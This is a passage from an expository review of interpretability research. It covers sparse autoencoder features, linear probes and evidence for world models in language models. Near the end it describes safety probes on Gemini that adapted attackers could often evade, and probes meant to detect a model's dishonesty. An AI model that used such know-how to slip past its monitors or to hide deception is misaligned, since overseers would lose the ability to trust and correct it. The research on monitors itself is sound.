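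Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a close match in the reference rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%. Most benchmark scores were only weakly related to this increase. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with the least data, and several other scores rose and fell without a clear trend. These include the two tests that Chanin found unreliable, so a flat score is not always evidence that the autoencoder has stopped improving. The reconstruction result does not have this problem, and it shows that an autoencoder can reproduce a network's activations accurately long before its features stabilize.

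The 29% may overstate reproducibility. In two of three examples that Ghosh and colleagues give, a feature and its match have the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely by chance among thousands of features, so the runs probably began from the same starting weights. Changing the seed as well as the data could reduce the overlap further.

By their theorem, runs with different seeds should learn the same features if there is enough data, training succeeds, and all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features. Nobody knows whether the last condition holds for language models. Agreement between seeds would not prove that the features are correct either, because if the sparsity penalty favours the wrong dictionary, as it did with the two neighbouring discs, every run could converge on the same wrong features.

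### Features against simple probes

Another way to judge features is by their usefulness. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) reasoned that if an autoencoder separates a model's activations into meaningful concepts, a classifier built from a few of its features should need less data and be less affected by misleading data than one built from raw activations. They tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to deciding whether one sentence follows from another, mostly with Gemma-2-9B.

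For each task, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared these SAE probes with five standard methods on the raw activations, including an ordinary linear probe. To keep the comparison fair, they chose among methods without using the test answers. They picked the method that did best on validation data, recorded its test score, and checked whether adding the SAE probes to the options raised that score.

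With plenty of clean data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, or by making one class up to 19 times as common as the other. The SAE probes still gave no meaningful improvement on average. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because the validation labels were wrong as well, they compared SAE probes directly with linear probes, and the SAE probes did no better.

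SAE probes often did worse than linear probes when the test data differed in kind from the training data. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. The feature was not active at all on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", fit the passages used to write it but did not correctly predict the feature's behavior on other text.

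Kantamneni and colleagues also looked into why Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes. The Anthropic team had combined features from every word of a text, while they had used only the last word. Switching to every word raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% once the competing probes could also use every word. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly vanished in this way once the team had found a strong baseline.

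Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. Because of this and related work, the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

Sam Marks, a co-author of the board-game metrics, objected that such experiments do not test whether an autoencoder has decomposed the activations well. Even a perfect decomposition might not give better classifiers, because a linear probe trained on suitable labels is good at finding a direction that separates the labeled classes. A commenter in the same discussion added that the network's concept may differ slightly from the one in the labels. An autoencoder that found the network's version of "harmful intent" exactly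 would then match the labels less accurately than a probe fitted to the researchers' version.

The DeepMind participants in the discussion replied that a complete and clean decomposition should have done better than this. They would have accepted a small gap, but they thought a large one suggested that the autoencoder had missed the right concepts. They had also changed their minds for other reasons, including failures on other tasks and known defects in the features.

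Marks's objection is valid but limited. An autoencoder that does worse than a linear probe has not necessarily failed as a test of what a network represents, since the probe has labels and the autoencoder does not. But the size of the gap can be informative. If a property is easy to recover with a linear probe but not with any small group of features, the dictionary has either missed the property or spread it over many features, as happened with most of Othello's squares.

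### Discovering unknown concepts

*Position* (2025), which defends autoencoders, argues that the negative results come from the wrong kind of task. In probing and similar work, the researcher supplies a concept and the method acts on it. An autoencoder's strength is finding concepts that nobody supplied, such as an unsuspected cause of bias in a model or an unknown predictor of patients' health.

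Kantamneni and colleagues found problems in two datasets by examining sparse autoencoder features. In a task that separates human writing from text written by ChatGPT, one feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 although it responded mainly to punctuation. It could do so because the AI-written passages more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels.

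An ordinary linear probe could have led to both discoveries. When the researchers ran one over millions of words of other text, it too was most active on punctuation. A probe trained on the grammar labels also flagged mislabelled sentences. On those sentences, though, the single autoencoder feature was considerably more accurate than the probe. This makes sense because a probe with thousands of weights can learn the errors in its labels, which a single feature formed without labels cannot do.

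The defence therefore has some support, but it also weakens the claim made for autoencoders. A DeepMind participant in the discussion with Marks now compares autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which can suggest useful groupings without revealing the "true" directions a model uses. Marks largely agreed. A grouping can be worth investigating even if it depends on the random seed, as long as someone then tests it by other means.

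### What a present or absent feature indicates

Suppose an autoencoder trained on Othello-GPT has a feature that is active whenever D5 belongs to the current player. This match with the board is good evidence that a weighted sum and a threshold can read D5's ownership from the network's activations, because the autoencoder computes each feature in roughly that way. It is evidence that the network learned this information only if autoencoders fitted to an untrained network have no such feature. The feature is a better candidate for a variable the network itself uses if training with other random seeds also produces it and if changing it alters the network's moves accordingly. A clear written description of the feature does not replace any of these tests, because features of random networks also have clear descriptions.

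Not finding a feature is weaker evidence than finding one. A dictionary may lack a feature for D5 because the property is rare, because this training run divided the space differently, or because the sparsity penalty favoured combinations of squares. A linear probe for D5 can test whether the network represents the square, and it is easy to train once the labels exist.

Even when the dictionary contains the right feature, that feature's inactivity on one input doesn't prove that the information is missing. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Top-k autoencoders on GPT-2 by checking whether features active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. In the largest autoencoder, common features did so about 96% of the time, but rare ones, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, did so only 58.5% of the time.

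Features usually disappeared because others displaced them from the top k. Suppose k is 3 and the four highest scores are 5.0, 2.1, 1.31 and 1.30. If a paraphrase lowers the third score to 1.29, the fourth feature replaces the third, which is set to zero. The output of a linear probe along the same direction would fall by only 0.02. Features closest to the cutoff disappeared 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it.

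Allowing more active features, by raising k from 32 to 128, improved reconstruction but lowered the average stability of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, because the added places go to features with similar scores. Some of the losses may be legitimate, since a rare feature can stand for a particular wording that the paraphrase removed. Huang and colleagues found a training method that raised the stability of rare features by about 9 percentage points. Without such a correction, a monitor that treats an inactive feature as proof that the model is not representing something could be wrong after a change of wording.

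## Whether results from board games carry over to language models

Testing whether a model represents the state of the world is harder with ordinary text than with Othello. The full state of the situation a text describes is unknown, so researchers probe for a few properties they can label, and the labels often depend on human judgement. Text also describes the state more directly than a list of moves does. If a sentence mentions a locked door, a probe that seems to read the state of the door may only be detecting the word "locked". Word patterns in the training data provide further clues, because the names of neighbouring cities tend to appear in the same articles. Probes on language models therefore need baselines, unnecessary for board games, that measure how well these cues alone predict the property.

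### Objects in short stories and instructions

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, took two language models already trained on large collections of ordinary text, BART and T5, and trained them further on two kinds of text simple enough for a program to work out the true state. Alchemy texts list the coloured liquids in several beakers, then give human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld texts record a game in which a player explores rooms, opens containers and picks up objects. The models learned to predict how each text continued and never received the states as labels.

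For each object, a linear or bilinear probe predicted which facts were true at the end of the text, such as whether the second beaker held three units of green. In Alchemy, the probe used only the activations at the words that first described the beaker. Those words come before the instructions, but BART and T5 process their input in both directions, so the activations can reflect what happens later. The table gives the share of objects for which the probe predicted every fact correctly.

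| Method | Alchemy (%) | TextWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| Probe on T5 without the further training | 74.1 | 94.3 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Guessing each object's commonest final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

The Alchemy result is weaker than it looks because most beakers end in the state they started in, so guessing that nothing changed is usually right. The probe on T5 closed about a third of the gap between that guess and a perfect score. In TextWorld, it closed 83% of the gap between the better baseline guess and a perfect score, which is closer to the 92% for linear probes on Othello-GPT. The probe got every object right in only 14% of Alchemy texts and 54% of TextWorld texts.

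If each activation held a record of the whole text, the probe, rather than the model, could be working out the state from the instructions. The activations for words describing one beaker should then predict the contents of another equally well. They did not in Alchemy, where probes that used the wrong beaker's words scored barely above 32.4%. In TextWorld, using another object's words lowered the score by only a few points, so the control does not rule out such a record there.

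The researchers also edited the activations without using a probe. They wrote pairs of texts that described the same beakers, one ending with an instruction to empty beaker 1 and the other with an instruction to empty beaker 2. In the first text's activations, they replaced the activations for the description of beaker 2 with the corresponding ones from the second text. No text had produced this combination, which should represent two empty beakers. The next instruction T5 generated was compatible with both beakers being empty 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the two unedited texts. For BART, the figures were 58%, 20% and 16%.

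The swap is good evidence that the models use information stored with each beaker, but it moved everything the activations held. The activations may have recorded that the last instruction drained beaker 2, rather than that the beaker was empty. Draining only part of the liquid would have distinguished the two possibilities. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use this study as their example of a local world model, because there is no evidence that the same representation explains the model's output on unrelated text.

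### Maps of places and dates

A language model also has knowledge that is not in its input. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether this knowledge includes a map and a timeline. They ran the names of tens of thousands of places, people, works and events through Llama-2, a family of open language models, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the activation at the end of each name.

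A probe could score well even if the model did not represent the coordinates of places. Suppose the activation contains one number that is 1 for places in France and 0 elsewhere, and another that is 1 for places in Japan and 0 elsewhere. A probe with weights of 46 and 36 on these numbers would give every French place a latitude of 46 degrees and every Japanese place a latitude of 36, which is roughly right. The model would represent only which country a place is in, and the latitudes would come from the probe's weights.

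Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility and tested it by leaving whole countries, states or periods out of the probe's training data. A probe that only adds up country labels would have no useful weight for a country left out of training. They measured the *proximity error*, the share of all predictions that fall closer to a place's true location than that place's own prediction. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. These are the results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

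| Data | R² of linear probe | Group left out | Error with the group included | Error with the group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.911 | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.835 | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
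| News headlines | 0.746 | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Probes with a hidden layer did little or no better than linear ones. When the researchers left a country out of the probes' training data, the error more than doubled but stayed far below chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location, because broader labels could produce the same result. For instance, a probe could use a number for "in Asia" to put Japan in roughly the right part of the world. Leaving out a century increased the error only slightly, which is unsurprising because most of the missing centuries have neighbours on both sides.

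To look for evidence that the model uses the information it represents, one experiment fixed the value of a single neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model. This changed the decade in which the model placed a famous song, a film and a book. The neuron therefore affects dates in the output, but the experiment did not edit the representation that the probes had found.

### What word associations already contain

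Word co-occurrence statistics may already contain a rough map. The right baseline is therefore a set of word vectors that come from the same kind of text but only summarise which words appear near each other. An untrained network is not a useful baseline here because it has none of the associations that any model learns from text. If the same probe does equally well on the word vectors, co-occurrence is enough to explain its success on a language model.

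Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why such vectors should contain a map. They assume that how often two places or dates appear together, beyond what their overall frequencies predict, depends only on the distance between them:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j).

For evenly spaced positions on a loop, they proved that the vectors' directions of greatest variance are then waves, sines and cosines of position, with the slowest waves strongest. A linear probe can add waves together to recover the position itself. If x runs from −1 to 1,

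x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

The first wave accounts for 61% of the variance in x, the first three for 83%, and the first ten for 94%. A linear probe can therefore recover position quite accurately from a few directions that arise from counting words.

Word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of language models both showed the predicted patterns for months, years and American states. The patterns can appear even when the places or dates never occur together. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months, the word vectors still put the months in order around a circle. Other words supplied the missing information. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August. Longitude is also a loop, and *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found signs that an embedding model may represent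 it as one.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) made the direct comparison, using the same places, historical figures and train-test split as Gurnee and Tegmark. One baseline averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in each name. Another used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a fixed vector based on the words around links to it.

| Source of the probe's input | R², latitude and longitude | Median error (km) | Correlation within countries, latitude and longitude | R², year of death |
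|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07, 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25, 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21, 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 | 0.36, 0.24 | 0.82 |

The article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and come close to Llama-2 on dates. Barenholtz accepts that they have an advantage, because each belongs to a known place or person, whereas a language model has to infer which one a name refers to. They still show that fixed associations can support R² values that had looked like evidence of a map. R² can also be high without precise locations. Guessing the average position for each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude.

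A map should also order places within a country, and Llama-2's activations contain more of this ordering than the low correlations suggest. Barenholtz removed the part of the activations that a linear function of the country could predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. For all places with GloVe vectors, the correlations within countries rose from 0.35 and 0.23 to 0.55 and 0.53. After Barenholtz also removed what the word vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. The word vectors therefore don't account for most of the ordering within countries, though a richer set of associations might.

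With whole continents left out, every method did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. When Barenholtz left out blocks of death years, Llama-2 had an R² of 0.19, while the word and article vectors had negative scores. Llama-2 has clearly learned more than these simple vectors contain, but the comparison doesn't show whether the additional information is a map or just better associations.

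### Programs with reassigned meanings

Inventing a new situation for each test avoids inherited associations. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, using synthetic descriptions of where objects stood. They concluded that language models represent the layout linearly. But a model can learn about an invented situation only from the text, so its activations may hold just a record of the words, from which the probe computes the state.

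Jin and Rinard designed their control for the robot-programming model to detect this. They gave the robot's instructions two sets of new meanings and trained fresh probes for each set on the same activations.

| Instruction in the program | Mirrored meaning | Scrambled meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right | Turn left | Move forward |
| Turn left | Turn right | Turn right |
| Move forward | Move forward | Turn left |
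| Pick up a marker | Pick up a marker | Turn right |
| Put down a marker | Put down a marker | Turn left |

Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move forward, turn right". Under the real meanings, it ends one square east of where it started, facing south. Under the mirrored meanings, it ends one square west, also facing south. Under the scrambled meanings, it moves one square north, turns left and moves one square west.

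If the activations hold only a list of the instructions, probes should do about equally well with all three sets of meanings. If they hold the robot's real state, probes should do best with the real meanings and only slightly worse with the mirrored ones, because a probe can reflect the real path, at least when no obstacle blocks it. Probes should do worst with the scrambled meanings, because the scrambled state is hard to predict from the real one. The accuracies followed this order.

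| Probe | Real meanings (%) | Mirrored (%) | Scrambled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

However, the scrambled meanings are an unfair control because they make the robot's direction harder to track, even from a perfect list of the instructions. Four of the five scrambled instructions turn the robot, compared with two of the five real ones. The mirrored meanings avoid this problem, and the drop with them is only 1.7 to 5.9 points. A probe with two hidden layers also predicts the scrambled states better than a linear probe predicts the real ones, so a strong probe can evidently compute much of the state itself.

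Even the mirrored comparison does not rule out that the probes rely on a record of the text before each program. That text shows the grids as they should be at the end, under the real meanings. A record of it would help a probe predict the robot's real state, especially near the end of the program, but would be less useful for the mirrored state. Repeating the test on a model that receives no final grids would remove this possibility. The probes' accuracy rose in step with the model's ability to write correct programs over the second half of training, which fits Jin and Rinard's explanation. They did not edit the activations, so they did not test whether the model uses the states.

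### Language models that plan

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) studied a general language model in settings where the full state is known. They trained the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to write plans in two standard planning domains. In Blocksworld, a robot arm stacks and unstacks blocks to build a given arrangement. In Logistics, aeroplanes carry packages between cities. After training, about 99% of the model's plans reached the goal on new problems similar in size to those in training.

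The researchers stopped each plan at a random step, added each possible next action separately, and trained a linear probe to classify the action as valid or invalid. Because often over 90% of actions are invalid, they used F1 scores, on which a probe that always answers "invalid" gets zero. The probes reached an F1 score of about 1.0 from the middle layers onwards.

Other linear probes predicted each fact about the state, and their scores varied widely. In Blocksworld, they predicted almost perfectly whether the arm was empty but did badly on which block was on which. With five blocks, Blocksworld has 36 possible facts, and 20 of them have the form "this block is on that one", so the probes missed a large part of the state. In Logistics, they did worst on package locations. Emami and colleagues conclude that the model recovers the planning domain only partially.

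The near-perfect validity scores suggest that the model represents more of the state than this. Taking block A off block B is valid only if A is on B, so the model must distinguish true from false "on" facts when the text names those two blocks. It may work out such facts only when an action makes them relevant, instead of keeping track of them all. The probes may also have had too little data. There were 166 test plans, and a fifth were held out to test the probes, so each state probe seems to have had about 130 training examples. Most "on" facts are also rarely true, and Emami and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may explain the pattern.

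The probe results also did not match the model's predictions. The researchers counted how often the model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. The table gives the results for models that output only actions, without describing the state between them.

| Training plans | Blocksworld (%) | Logistics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random valid actions | 80 | 82 |
| Random valid actions that never return to an earlier state | 36 | 33 |
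| Efficient plans from a planning program | 9 | 4 |

Validity probes did well on all of these models. Emami and colleagues compare this to findings that language models contain information that does not appear in their answers. A simpler explanation is that a model trained on efficient plans learns to give low probability to valid actions that waste time, much as an Othello network trained on championship games learns to give low probability to bad moves. This training does not teach the model to rank a useless action above an impossible one, even if its activations distinguish them.

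The validity probes still worked well on problems with six to ten blocks, more than any training problem had, but planning largely failed. With six blocks, the model trained on efficient plans reached the goal 59% of the time, and the one trained on unrestricted random actions never did. With ten blocks, no model reached it more than 6% of the time. Planning also requires choosing among valid actions, so accurate probes do not guarantee good plans. The researchers did not edit the activations, and they say it is unclear whether the representations play any part in planning.

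### Probes on changed data

The validity probes still worked with extra blocks, but probes on ordinary text often fail when the test data differ from the training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that existing designs generalised poorly from short training inputs to long ones.

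A probe that averages its score over a text can miss a harmful passage just because the text is long. Suppose, for simplicity, that 20 harmful words score 5 each and every other word scores −1. In a text of 100 words, the average is 0.2, which counts as harmful. In a text of 10,000 words with the same harmful passage, the average is −0.99. The model may represent the passage equally well in both cases. Kramár and colleagues handled long inputs better with probes that use the highest scores instead of the average, but these probes also needed varied training data, and attackers who adapted to them could still often evade them.

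A probe can also fail when the subject or style changes, because it may have learned something that only accompanies the property. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on emails and tested them on new emails and on text messages. With ten or fewer examples of spam, adding many ordinary emails to the training data raised the average AUROC by 0.045 on emails but only 0.012 on text messages. The share of spam caught at a false-alarm rate of 1% rose by 9 percentage points on emails and fell by 3 on text messages. Most of what the probes learned from the extra examples was therefore about emails. Classifiers built on SAE features also lost accuracy when the data changed, as the "living room" feature did in French.

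Text that never names a property can still contain words that correlate with it. In a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers looked for representations of emotions using stories that never named the emotion. Barenholtz tested whether this precaution was enough, using stories that another language model had written under the same instructions. Averages of fixed word vectors could distinguish each of 12 emotions from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. A story about grief uses related vocabulary even if the word "grief" never appears, so a probe that identifies the emotion in such stories may be detecting only the vocabulary.

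A probe meant to detect truth could instead detect something correlated with it. For example, if a model's activations record how strongly a city and a country are associated, a probe trained on simple statements about where cities are could detect that association rather than whether the statements are true.

| Statement | City and country associated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
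| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | No | Yes |

A probe trained on statements like the first two can score perfectly by tracking the association, and will then be wrong about both of the others. If the activations record only the association and whether the sentence contains "not", truth is the exclusive-or of those two features, so no linear probe can classify all four cases correctly. Testing on negated sentences would reveal this mistake, but not every other correlate of truth that a probe might track, such as how often people repeat a claim.

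A probe for dishonesty must also distinguish lies from sincere mistakes. Tyagi and Heimersheim tried to separate the two by using only questions that the model had answered correctly under neutral conditions, so that a false answer under pressure could not be due to ignorance. But in the remaining examples, the dishonest answers are exactly the false ones, so a probe could still succeed by detecting falsehood. Ruling this out would require testing the probe on wrong answers that the model gives sincerely.
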